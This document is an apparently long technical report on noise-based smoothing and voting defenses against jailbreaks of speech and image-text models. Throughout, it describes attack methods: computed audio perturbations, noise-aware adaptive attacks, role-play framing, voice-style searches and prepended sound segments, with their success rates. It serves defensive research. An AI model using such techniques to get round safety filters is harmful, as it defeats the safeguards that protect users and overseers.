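The theorem does not cover an extra copy without added noise, like the one in SmoothGuard, because an attack can make its answer certain to be harmful. Suppose each noisy copy has a 63 percent chance of producing a harmless answer, and the system takes a majority vote on the verdicts, counting ties as harmless. With ten noisy copies, the vote fails 12 percent of the time. If a clean copy with a harmful answer replaces one of the ten, the vote fails 21 percent of the time.

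Returning the model's answer to the original recording, as SmoothLLM's quality-preserving version does, is riskier than counting that answer as a vote. The certificate covers an average over noisy recordings, and a single exact waveform contributes nothing to that average. The certificate would still be correct if the model gave harmless answers to every noisy copy and a harmful answer to the original.

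### A harmless verdict leaves the wording open

The smoothed system of Seferis and colleagues returns only a label, but someone who asks a voice assistant a question needs an answer. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) has the same limit for written prompts. Its procedure returns "Safe", "Harmful" or "Abstain", along with the number of token changes that cannot alter the verdict.

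Such a certificate does not cover attacks that make an answer wrong without making it harmful. If a perturbation changes the bank's opening time in the answer from "nine" to "ten", the answer is judged harmless both before and after the attack, so the certificate holds even though the user is given the wrong time.

The assistant can also return a harmful answer when the verdict is harmless. In the earlier example, the judge missed 30 percent of harmful answers and passed 60 percent of all answers. The harmful answers it missed made up 17 percent of all answers, so an assistant that picks at random from the answers the judge passed would return a harmful one 29 percent of the time.

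A fixed refusal avoids this problem. The judge could label each answer as a refusal or not, and the assistant could play one recorded sentence whenever refusals win the vote. The verdict then determines the exact words, so a certificate for the finite vote also covers what the person hears. Seferis and colleagues consider this the most important case for content moderation, because a system that refuses a harmful request should still refuse it after any small change to the input. A fixed refusal doesn't help with requests that the assistant should answer.

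### Certifying the meaning of an answer

Grouping by meaning could protect the content of ordinary answers. Seferis and colleagues prove their result for two kinds of answer and say that extending it to more is straightforward. Open-ended answers raise two difficulties that don't arise in the proof for two kinds.

The largest group may hold less than half of the copies. If 40 percent of noisy copies give one meaning and no other meaning has more than 20 percent, the version of the theorem that uses the runner-up's share gives a radius of 0.29σ. CERTIFY, the standard procedure, would abstain, because it treats all the remaining copies as sharing one other meaning. To use the runner-up's share, a developer must prove an upper limit on the share of every other group, including meanings that have not yet appeared in the sample.

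The groups also depend on the order in which the answers arrive, as with the bank that opens "around nine". The theorem requires a classifier that labels each noisy copy regardless of the other copies. Without one, the votes are not independent draws, and the usual confidence calculation doesn't apply.

The developer can avoid both difficulties by fixing a reference answer first. The system would get the reference, such as "The bank opens at nine", from a small batch of copies. It would then draw a fresh batch and check only whether each answer means the same as the reference, which makes it a fixed classifier with two labels. If 700 of 1,000 fresh copies match, the lower bound on the true share of matches at 99.9 percent confidence is about 65 percent, and the radius is about 0.4σ. For a five-second recording, this covers perturbations at least 57 dB quieter than the added noise.

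The model that compares meanings can accept a false match or reject a true one, just as a harm judge can err in either direction. If it accepts "ten" as a match for "nine", the defense may certify a majority that doesn't exist. The reference may also be wrong from the start.

### A limit on how far the answer can move

Center smoothing, a method by Kumar and Goldstein, returns the center of the half of the outputs that lie closest together. It guarantees a limit on how far the output can move when the input changes by less than a given amount.

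Kumar and Goldstein prove that if a ball of radius R around the original smoothed output holds more than half of the outputs for every perturbation up to the chosen size, no such perturbation can move the smoothed output by more than 2R. The smoothed output for an attacked recording is the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of that recording's outputs. This ball has a radius of at most R, because the original ball already holds more than half. The two balls' shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one output lies in both. That output is within R of each center, so the centers are at most 2R apart.

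In practice, the program chooses one of the sampled outputs as the center, which raises the limit to 3R. The ball of radius R around that center must hold enough outputs to allow for the votes a perturbation could change. With Kumar and Goldstein's margin for sampling error, that means 87 percent of the outputs for a perturbation of size σ and 98 percent for one of size 2σ. By default, they use 10,000 copies to choose the center and a million to measure R, at 99 percent confidence.

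In a face detection test, researchers could guarantee that the box drawn around a face in an attacked picture would overlap the original box by at least 80 percent.

For free-form answers, a few bad outputs can make the bound useless. Suppose 95 percent of noisy copies lead to similar refusals and 5 percent to robbery instructions. A ball that holds 98 percent of the answers must include some of the instructions, so R is at least the distance from the chosen refusal to those instructions. The assistant could then return instructions and still be within the limit of 3R. A verdict vote on the same answers would have a radius of 1.64σ, which wouldn't cover a perturbation of 2σ either.

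The limit also depends on how distance is measured. Developers often compare embeddings by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them. This measure can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but only by up to a factor of two. For a squared distance with the same property, Kumar and Goldstein's limit grows from 3R to 10R. Scaling every embedding to length 1 and measuring the straight-line distance would keep the limit at 3R, but no two such embeddings are more than 2 apart, so the limit would guarantee nothing for R above 0.67.

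Even a tight limit on embedding distance would not guarantee that an answer is safe. "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding may place them close together. A refusal and a set of instructions may also be close if both discuss bank robbery. A safety guarantee would require showing that every possible answer within the limit is harmless. A judge cannot check them all, only those the model has produced.

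### When text and sound change together

The certificates for sound hold only if everything else in the input stays fixed. Some assistants also read text, such as a web page or a message, which an attacker may control. Separate certificates for the recording and the text would not cover an attacker who changes both.

For example, suppose 90 percent of noisy copies get the right label, which gives a radius of 1.28σ for the sound alone. Suppose also that a permitted change to the text could lower this share to 60 percent, which is still a majority. The radius for the sound would then be only 0.25σ. A sound perturbation of size σ would exceed this radius, even though the text change and the perturbation are each within their own certificates.

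Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case when an attacker changes both the text and the continuous input. Their method, hybrid smoothing, replaces random tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the continuous input. For each permitted amount of text change, they find the classifier that would lose the most votes and calculate how large a continuous perturbation can be without changing the decision. The mathematics would apply to a waveform, but they tested the method on images and census data.

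Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. They collected 400 internet memes whose picture and caption each seemed safe alone but were unsafe together. The attacker could alter the picture and append tokens to the text. On the 100 examples where at least one method gave a useful certificate, image-only smoothing had an average radius of 3.99. Hybrid smoothing reached 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. It certified an average of 3.07 added tokens, close to the 3.26 for text-only smoothing. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, hybrid smoothing certified an average of 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing.

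These radii depend heavily on a very low vote threshold. The smoothed filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046 percent of its noisy copies get that label, or about one in 22,000. For a threshold τ, the radius for the image alone is

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where p is now the share of copies labeled unsafe. With a threshold of one half, the second term is zero. With 0.0046 percent, it adds 3.91σ to every radius. The average of 3.99 must come from runs with σ = 1, because σ = 0.5, the other noise level in these tests, could not produce a radius that large with 10,000 copies. The low threshold therefore accounts for nearly all of it.

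Delattre and colleagues call this threshold conservative. It makes the filter flag an input even when a tiny share of its noisy copies are judged unsafe, but it also makes a large radius much easier to certify. The rule would be hard to apply in a deployed filter. If an attack pushes the unsafe share down to the threshold, the filter will miss it 63 percent of the time because none of the 10,000 copies will be judged unsafe. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless input, the filter will block that input 63 percent of the time.

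The paper tests an attack that optimizes the picture and the added text together, within the certified limits, to get as many safe verdicts as possible. The paper's description of the score is ambiguous, but on the reading that fits its conclusion, about 74 percent of noisy copies got a safe verdict. A majority vote would have let the input through, but the certificate still held because far more than the threshold of 0.0046 percent of copies were labeled unsafe.

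## What have experiments shown?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full vote on an audio-language model. Su and colleagues tested SmoothGuard only on images and left audio benchmarks to future work. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no later test, though they could have missed work published only elsewhere. The few existing experiments each cover part of the defense: a vote on images, a single noisy copy of speech, a vote on transcripts and a vote on written prompts.

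### SmoothGuard on images

Su and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two open 7-billion-parameter models that take an image and a written prompt. The harmful prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of more than 5,000 text-image pairs. They replaced the collection's images with one adversarial image per model, computed in advance to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. They ran each model with and without SmoothGuard, which used the original image and nine noisy copies (σ = 0.1). Llama Guard classified the final answers as harmful or not.

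The defense roughly halved the average attack success rate across seven categories of harm, from 41.4 to 23.5 percent on LLaVA and from 3.5 to 1.8 percent on Qwen. The reduction varied by category. On LLaVA, the rate fell from 51 to 17 percent for attacks that asked for help with fraud, but only from 54 to 46 percent for those that asked for sexual content.

The Qwen result rests on very few harmful answers. Its percentages correspond to about 22 among some 830 prompts without the defense and ten with it. The adversarial image hardly worked on Qwen even without the defense, so there was little to improve.

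A different weakness of the LLaVA result is that Su and colleagues don't report how often the model gives harmful answers to the same prompts with an ordinary image. If it answers some of them without an attack, noise has no attack to disrupt in those cases, and part of the remaining 23.5 percent would reflect weak safety training rather than a failure of the defense.

They also varied the noise from σ = 0.05 to σ = 0.5 on a subset of the prompts. Without the defense, 58.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The rate dropped to 30.9 percent at σ = 0.1 and to a low of 25.8 percent at σ = 0.3, then stayed roughly level. LLaVA's undefended rate for illegal activity in the main results was also 58.8 percent, and σ = 0.1 reduced it to 28.9 percent there. If the sweep used those 97 prompts, the two runs at σ = 0.1 differed by two successful attacks, and raising the noise from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.3 prevented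 only five more. The sweep shows that some noise helps a great deal, but it doesn't pinpoint the best level.

Su and colleagues tested ordinary use with POPE, a set of 9,000 image questions that checks whether a model claims to see things that aren't there. SmoothGuard at σ = 0.1 slightly raised Qwen's score and slightly lowered LLaVA's. On LLaVA-Bench, where another language model rates free-form answers, both models' scores changed little. Qwen's accuracy on a subset of POPE was highest between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 and declined gradually above 0.3. These tests include the clean copy, which should help on ordinary requests. They don't measure how often the defense causes a wrongful refusal.

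### How much of the improvement came from the vote?

SmoothGuard adds noise and chooses among ten answers. Su and colleagues don't report results for one noisy copy without a vote, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the vote.

If 41.4 percent of attacks succeed without a defense and 23.5 percent succeed against a plain majority vote over eleven copies, then between 18 and 28 percent would have succeeded against a single noisy copy. This range follows from the voting arithmetic, assuming that noise never turns a failed attack into a successful one.

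At the low end of that range, about a quarter of all attacks work on 70 percent of their noisy copies, and the rest never work. The vote then raises the attack success rate from 18 to 23.5 percent. At the high end, 22 percent of attacks work on every copy, and another 19 percent work on 30 percent of their copies. The vote stops most of the second group, which lowers the success rate from 28 to 23.5 percent.

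Under these assumptions, noise alone accounts for at least 13 of the 18 percentage points, and the vote contributes at most about four. SmoothGuard also uses clustering and a clean copy, so its true range could be wider. Still, its halving of attack success is mainly evidence that noise helps, and it doesn't rule out that the vote does harm.

### Why the noise level doesn't carry over to sound

Su and colleagues recommend σ between 0.1 and 0.2. A developer who copied those values into a voice assistant would drown out the user.

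Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and average around 0.5 in a picture of medium brightness, so noise with σ = 0.1 is 14 dB below the image. A speech waveform swings around zero, and its typical amplitude in the earlier examples was 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.1 is therefore as loud as the voice, and noise with σ = 0.2 is 6 dB louder.

| σ | Signal-to-noise ratio for speech with an amplitude of 0.1 |
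|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 dB |
| 0.1 | 0 dB |
| 0.02 | 14 dB |
| 0.01 | 20 dB |
| 0.0063 | 24 dB |
| 0.0001 | 60 dB |

The last two rows mark the range Peri and colleagues tested on speech, so the lower end of the range for images is 16 times their loudest noise. *SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defense that steers a model's internal activations toward refusal. Its test disturbances include noise at σ = 0.01, which the paper describes as the standard setup for audio.

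Matching the signal-to-noise ratio instead of σ would not solve the problem. Much of an image's energy is its overall brightness, which carries little information about what the picture shows, whereas a speech waveform has no such constant part. Speech also varies from moment to moment. Noise 14 dB below the average level of a sentence can still mask a soft consonant that may be all that distinguishes two words. The same σ masks more of the speech when a person talks quietly or stands far from the microphone. The right noise level has to come from tests on speech with the encoder that the assistant uses.

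### One noisy copy of a spoken question

The closest test on jailbreaks of speech models, by Peri and colleagues in 2024, did not use voting. They recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions at two sampling rates, which gave 360 recordings. For each of four models they had trained, they attacked the recordings that the model had originally handled safely. They then added noise once to each attacked recording and ran the model on it once. Claude 2.1, a commercial language model, judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer was unsafe and relevant to the question.

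Two of the four models use Flan-T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and two use Mistral, which has 7 billion. The table gives the attack success rate by noise level.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe speech | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe speech | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
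| The same, with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even noise at 60 dB, about as faint as the perturbations, stopped more than 90% of the otherwise successful attacks. Louder noise stopped nearly all of them.

The harmful answers that remain at 30 dB may have little to do with the attack. Peri and colleagues also tested the original recordings, without the perturbation, by adding random noise at 30 dB and counting a recording as jailbroken if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. In the order of the table, this happened for 0.6, 1.7, 3.4 and 7.3 percent of recordings. If the tries were independent, a single try would produce a harmful answer in about 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.5 percent of cases. The rates for attacked recordings with the same level of noise were similar, at 0.0, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.2 percent, so the perturbation seems to have lost its effect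 entirely. At 60 dB, by contrast, attacked recordings clearly produced harmful answers more often than recordings with noise alone on all four models.

A majority vote could therefore add little. At 30 dB, it could lower the attack success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points on any of these models. The result also depends on the attack, which stopped at its first success. A vote might matter more against perturbations that succeed by a wider margin, but nobody ran the same test with those. The attacks in this table also did not account for the noise.

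Noise could lower the measured attack success rate simply by garbling the request. If "launder money" becomes "lend money", the answer is irrelevant and the attack counts as a failure. Peri and colleagues don't report how many answers to the noisy recordings were irrelevant. But in their tests on harmless questions, most still got a useful answer, which suggests that garbling explains only a small part of the drop.

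Results differed on SpeechGPT, a public model. Noise without any perturbation led to a harmful answer in at least one of three tries for 20.3 percent of recordings at 30 dB and 22.2 percent at 60 dB. Noise at 60 dB has about a thirtieth of the amplitude of noise at 30 dB, so the slightly higher rate suggests that the noise contributed little. SpeechGPT may give a different answer each time, and some of those answers are harmful. Peri and colleagues didn't repeat the questions without noise, which would have tested this. If harmful answers are scattered at random across recordings, each try has a 7 or 8 percent chance of producing one, and a majority vote would remove nearly all of them, but it wouldn't if the same few questions cause them every time.

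### What the noise costs in useful answers

Peri and colleagues also asked three of their models 100 harmless questions in synthetic speech, on topics from arithmetic to rewriting text. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge considered helpful.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe speech | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe speech | 79% | 70% | 71% |
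| The same, with extra safety training on text | 81% | 73% | 69% |

According to the paper's main text, the effect on helpfulness is not significant, but the appendix shows that the two stronger models lost up to 15 percent of their noise-free scores. The weakest model lost 29 percent of its score at 30 dB. With only 100 questions, each of these changes is within about two standard errors of zero if the runs are treated as independent samples. But all six are losses, so some loss is likely.

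Noise at 60 dB lowered the Mistral models' scores by 8 or 9 points, which is odd because hardly anyone would hear noise that faint and it should not hide any words. Perhaps these models learned to follow instructions from clean synthetic speech and respond badly to any background noise. Peri and colleagues suggest adding noise during training, which might remove this part of the drop.

Helpfulness was not measured at 48 dB, where attack success was already below 5 percent, or at 24 dB, so the best balance between safety and usefulness is unknown even for the models tested.

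A vote on harm would not recover the lost answers. Grouping answers by meaning might, as in the example of the bank's opening hours, but nobody has measured this on speech.

### Voting on transcripts

The best evidence on what voting adds beyond noise alone comes from speech recognition. Olivier and Raj tested two recognizers on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a recognizer gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. Without added noise, the rate was 9.7 percent for DeepSpeech2 and 5.7 percent for a more recent Transformer.

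Noise alone made transcripts much less accurate. Three methods, which were also tested in combination, reduced the errors: filtering noise from the recording with a standard filter before transcription, training the recognizer for one more round on noisy speech, and taking a word-by-word ROVER vote over 16 transcripts. Each table cell gives the word error rate for one noisy copy, followed by the rate for the vote.

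| Recognizer | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 | 27% → 20% | 63% → 50% |
| DeepSpeech2 with denoising | 17% → 14% | 33% → 26% |
| DeepSpeech2 retrained on noise | 11% → 9% | 16% → 12% |
| Transformer with denoising | 9.1% → 8.1% | 19% → 15% |

In seven of the eight cases, the vote removed 18 to 26 percent of the errors that one noisy copy would have produced. In the eighth, the Transformer at σ = 0.01, it removed 11 percent. The effect was quite steady whether the recognizer handled noise well or badly, but it was modest compared with denoising or retraining. At σ = 0.02, denoising DeepSpeech2's input removed about half of its errors, and retraining removed three quarters.

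The number of copies mattered little. On the plain DeepSpeech2, the error rates were 21 and 52 percent with 8 transcripts, and 20 and 50 percent with either 16 or 32. Averaging the recognizer's internal scores over 100 copies barely helped, with error rates of 25 and 62 percent.

With the vote, the retrained recognizer reached 9 percent at σ = 0.01, slightly better than the original recognizer did without noise. A voice assistant trained in the same way might therefore lose very little accuracy to the noise. But a developer who adds the vote to an existing model without retraining it gets the results in the first row.

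The tables give the noise level σ as 0.01 and 0.02, but the description of the defenses gives 0.1 and 0.2 and equates these with signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 14 dB and 7 to 11 dB. For σ = 0.1, such ratios would require extremely loud speech, with an average amplitude of 0.3 to 0.5, so the smaller values are more plausible. The two ranges also don't fit each other, since doubling σ should lower the ratio by 6 dB, not 3. In any case, the noise was much louder than in the experiments by Peri and colleagues, which used ratios of 24 to 60 dB.

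Olivier and Raj then tested DeepSpeech2 on 100 recordings with attacks that took the noise into account. They tried to make the recognizer output a sentence they had chosen, while keeping the perturbation as quiet as possible.

| Recognizer | Word error rate without an attack | Perturbation the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB |
| With MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Retrained, vote, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
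| Denoised, vote, σ = 0.01 | 17% | 10 dB |
| Retrained, vote, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |
| Denoised, vote, σ = 0.02 | 31% | 5 dB |

The attack produced all or nearly all of its target sentence every time, but the defense made a louder perturbation necessary. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 to 5 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude was about 13 times as large. Olivier and Raj consider a perturbation easy to hear when the ratio is below 20 to 25 dB.

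A lower figure in the last column can reflect poor speech recognition as well as better protection. The recognizer in the bottom row gets almost a third of the words wrong without an attack, and a system that has trouble recognizing any sentence is also harder to force into producing a particular one. At the same noise level, the retrained recognizer is much more accurate but slightly easier to attack.

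In a second test, the attacker only tried to ruin the transcript. A perturbation at 25 dB made the undefended DeepSpeech2 get every word wrong, while the defended systems did not fail this badly until 10 to 15 dB.

All the defended systems in these attacks used voting. Olivier and Raj compared voting with a single noisy copy only on clean speech, so the consistent reduction of about a fifth in errors measures how well voting corrects random mishearing. An attack pushes every copy toward the same wrong words, so voting may correct far fewer of those errors.

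### Voting on written prompts

The text experiments from 2023 come closest to comparing a jailbreak with and without the vote. Even without a vote, the random changes that Robey and colleagues made often cut attack success more than tenfold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the SmoothLLM experiments, reports that a vote over more than six copies with randomly replaced characters brought attack success below 1 percent on both language models tested. The random changes therefore accounted for most of the reduction in these attacks' success, and the vote stopped most of the attacks that still got through.

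Those attacks used GCG's strings of odd characters, which are easy to stop. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, also reduced their success to nearly zero, and it needs no copies. SmoothLLM's advantage was clearer on PAIR attacks, which succeeded significantly less often against it than against any other defense in the comparison.

This is encouraging for voting in general but hard to apply to audio, because every noisy copy still contains the whole perturbation. PAIR also has no counterpart among computed perturbations, because it changes the words of the request.

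### Smoothing the input of a voice agent

The closest thing to a test on a current speech model is in a September 2026 preprint by Shamsaie and Modarressi, who compared their own defense with several others on their live voice agent. One of the others was "input smoothing", for which they cite Olivier and Raj. They don't state how many noisy copies it used or how it combined the agent's replies, so it's unclear whether it used a vote.

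The attacks were as loud as the speech could hide, and they were designed with knowledge of each defense. Input smoothing reduced the success rate from 91.7 to 28.9 percent for attacks meant to force a chosen response, from 88.4 to 26.1 percent for attacks meant to silence the agent, and from 76.2 to 24.4 percent for jailbreaks. Training the agent on noisy recordings lowered the jailbreak rate only to 33.0 percent, while training it on attacked recordings lowered it to 15.8 percent.

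Input smoothing also reduced quality more than any other defense in the comparison. The word error rate rose from 7.4 to 9.8 percent. An automatic rating of how natural the agent's voice sounds fell from 3.91 to 3.62, and a score for taking turns in conversation fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Live conversation depends on turn-taking, though it matters little to an assistant that waits for a complete question.

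These figures suggest that random noise can still reduce jailbreaks considerably when the attacker expects it. But they come from a single preprint that mainly promotes a different defense, so there was more reason to tune that defense than the ones it was compared with. The figures also don't show how well a single noisy copy would have worked.

### Other defenses tested on speech

Most recent defenses for audio-language models work inside the model or add a fixed signal instead of random noise. Experiments on these defenses provide little evidence about voting, but they show how the models react to noise and how far a reported success can be trusted.

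In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, with 246 harmful questions spoken in three synthetic voices. Perturbations computed for each recording succeeded 79 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92 percent on LLaMA-Omni. Random noise never succeeded on either model, although it could change each sample by up to 25/255, or about 0.1. If the samples run from −1 to 1, this noise is loud, only about 5 dB below speech with an amplitude of 0.1.

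When the perturbation fails, these models seem to refuse a harmful question reliably, even through heavy noise. None of the 246 tries succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below about 1.2 percent. This favors majority voting, because the copies on which the attack fails should produce safe answers. The test doesn't show whether the models still understood the questions.

Djanibekov and colleagues argue that adding noise inevitably degrades a model's performance, and they modify its internal activations instead. They find the artificial neurons that react most strongly to a perturbation and, for example, replace their values with those from a denoised version of the recording. They report that these changes stop up to 99 percent of attacks with negligible effect on ordinary use.

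In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) add the same computed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording. The pattern is limited to frequency bands that strongly affect jailbreaks but have little effect on speech recognition, and it is meant to trigger the model's own tendency to refuse. They report an average attack success rate of 4.6 percent across four models with this defense. On Qwen2-Audio, two attacks designed for audio-language models succeeded 3.1 and 0.5 percent of the time. They also state that defenses borrowed from older audio attacks or from text jailbreaks are largely ineffective on these models. Adding noise is one such borrowed defense, but the statement is too broad to establish how well a majority vote over noisy copies would work.

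A year later, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same method. In *AEGIS*, they retrained ALMGuard on their own data and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with three collections of audio jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers did not fall on any of them. It went from 12.6 to 13.1 percent on one, from 16.7 to 22.7 percent on another, and from 42.5 to 43.6 percent on the last. The two groups used different attacks and training data, so neither result disproves the other. SmoothGuard's halving of attack success likewise comes from its designers' own tests of one kind of attack.

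In tests by Liao and colleagues, transcribing the recording first cut unsafe answers from 42.5 to 3.2 percent on jailbreaks hidden in conversations between several speakers, but raised them from 16.7 to 31.1 percent on a collection that includes requests in other languages and accents. A defense that changes the input can therefore help against one attack and do harm with another, and averaging the results would hide the harm.

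None of the six defenses that Liao and colleagues compared with their own uses random noise or voting. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models with a defensive prompt and an input filter, but not with smoothing. Even the broad comparisons of 2026 therefore include no results for an assistant that uses voting.

### Why the results can't simply be combined

Each design tested a different part of the defense.

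| Experiment | Model's input | Vote | Compared with one altered copy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Image and text | Yes, by clustering answers | No | Jailbreak |
| Peri and colleagues | Speech | No | One copy only | Jailbreak |
| Olivier and Raj | Speech, transcribed | Yes, word by word | On clean speech only | Wrong transcript |
| Robey and colleagues | Text | Yes, on verdicts | Yes | Jailbreak |
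| Shamsaie and Modarressi, input smoothing | Live speech | Not stated | No | Jailbreak, forced reply, silence |

The gap can't be filled by combining rows. For instance, the 2 percent of attacks that survived one noisy copy of speech can't be reduced by the fifth of errors that a vote removed from transcripts, because the two numbers measure different things. Mishearing is scattered across copies, so when one copy loses a word, most of the others may still have it. But a refusal is a single decision about the whole request, and a perturbation may change that decision on nearly every copy or on hardly any.

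The image and text experiments show that voting can produce a sensible result from free-form answers, and in text it coincided with a further drop in attack success. But they don't show how much voting would add for speech either, because that depends on how attack success under noise varies between attacked recordings, which none of these experiments measured.

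## Which attacks does the vote fail to reach?

Majority voting does little against attacks that depend on what a person says or how they say it, because the added noise leaves both intact. A story that gets the model to answer a harmful request on the original recording will probably work on most noisy copies too, and then the harmful answers win the vote. Noise more easily disrupts sounds computed to attack the model, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design the sounds with it in mind, and any attacker can try again after a refusal.

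| Attack | What makes it work | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Small computed perturbation | The exact shape of the waveform | Usually stops it |
| Perturbation built to withstand noise | A louder pattern that works across many noise draws | Stops some, and makes the rest easier to hear |
| Longer added sound segment | Several seconds of computed sound beside the request | Stops some |
| Change of voice, accent or language | The manner of speaking | Probably little |
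| Persuasive wording | The meaning of the request | Almost none |

### Why the meaning survives

The vote fails against an attack that consists entirely of a harmful story. The defense has to use noise that leaves ordinary questions understandable, and that noise leaves the story understandable too. Noise loud enough to hide the story would also hide an ordinary question, such as when a bank opens.

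Wrapping a harmful request in a role-play story also makes it longer. When Feng and colleagues did this, the average recording grew from about 6 to 25 seconds. A listener can miss a few words in a recording that long and still follow it. An accent or emotional tone also runs through the whole recording, so it remains audible through a hiss.

Two tests on Qwen2-Audio suggest that the wording of a harmful request matters. In a test by Djanibekov and colleagues, the model gave no harmful answers to plain harmful questions with loud random noise. *SARSteer* used quieter noise (σ = 0.01) on harmful requests from the Figstep-audio benchmark, and 27.2 percent of the attacks succeeded. With a computed perturbation instead of the noise, 24.4 percent succeeded. Wording probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, though they may also have judged answers differently.

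### What ten open models let through

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of spoken attacks, but they did not test smoothing. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests to synthetic speech and played them to ten open audio-language models. They also tested two defenses, a filter called VoiceShield that checks the recording before the model receives it and a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The table gives averages over the ten models.

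| Attack | No defense | Input filter | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak instructions | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing (role-play) | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 voice styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 changes to the signal | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
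| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Without a defense, narrative framing succeeded on 37.6 percent of requests. The models always chose their most likely next word, so they gave the same recording the same answer each time. The figure therefore does not measure the chance that the attack succeeds on one noisy copy. If noise changed none of the answers, a vote over eleven copies would leave the rate at 37.6 percent.

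The 45.8 percent success rate for voice styles counts a request as successful if any of its 20 versions worked. The versions varied in accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language. The first version always used an ordinary English voice, which succeeded only 7.1 percent of the time. A vote might help more against voice styles than against stories, because a voice that works after many others have failed may barely get the model to comply, and noise could make the model refuse some copies. Nobody has tested this by replaying the successful versions with noise.

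The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Narrative framing succeeded 5 percent of the time on Audio Flamingo 3 and 86 percent on Voxtral Small. Audio Flamingo 3 was still vulnerable to the search over voice styles, which succeeded on 55 percent of requests.

### A vote against persuasive text

*Breaking the Assumptions* directly tested majority voting against persuasive wording in text. It collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-play and invented personas, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.3 percent without a defense and 15.2 percent with SmoothLLM, which took a majority vote over ten copies of each prompt with random character changes.

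That rise is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of protection. SemanticSmooth did no better, at 16.0 percent. It rewrites the prompt instead of changing characters, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the persuasion along with the request.

The results varied mostly by model. Four of the six refused every prompt even with no defense. On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised attack success from 24 to 38 percent. On Granite 4.1, it lowered the rate from 56 to 49 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. SmoothLLM can raise attack success because voting amplifies a harmful majority, or because the altered characters weaken a borderline refusal.

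The attackers in this test prepared their prompts without knowing about the defenses. Character changes also disturb an input differently from hiss. But both leave meaning intact for the same reason, so voting over noisy audio copies may fail in the same way.

### Longer added sounds

An attacker can also place a separate segment of computed sound next to the request. The certificate doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to very quiet additions. With noise 30 dB below the speech, a three-second segment as loud as the voice would be about 2,000 times the radius that 10,000 copies can certify.

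The jailbreaks tested by Shamsaie and Modarressi put the same three-second segment before every request in a category. Noise may disrupt such a segment in practice. Even though the attacks took the defense into account, only about one in four got past input smoothing, compared with three in four without a defense.

Playing an attack through a loudspeaker weakens it further. In simulated rooms, attacks that tried to force a chosen reply succeeded 46.3 percent of the time without a defense, about half the rate for direct digital input. Input smoothing reduced the success rate in simulated rooms to 15.2 percent.

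### An attacker who expects the noise

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defense works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that this assumption makes a test measure the defense's strength rather than the attacker's ignorance.

Although the noise is random, the share of noisy copies on which an attack succeeds is fixed for a given recording. An attacker can estimate that share by averaging over many draws of the noise, then try to raise it above one half, which is enough to beat a plain majority vote. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this averaging as a general way to counter randomized defenses.

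Randomness alone therefore does not stop an informed attacker, but it generally forces them to use a louder perturbation.

Peri and colleagues tested one of their Flan-T5 models with a single noisy copy at 24 dB and no vote. Attacks that ignored the noise succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, while those that took it into account succeeded 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent on the undefended model. The average perturbation rose from 60 to 10 dB below the speech, so its amplitude grew about 300-fold, to about a third of the voice's.

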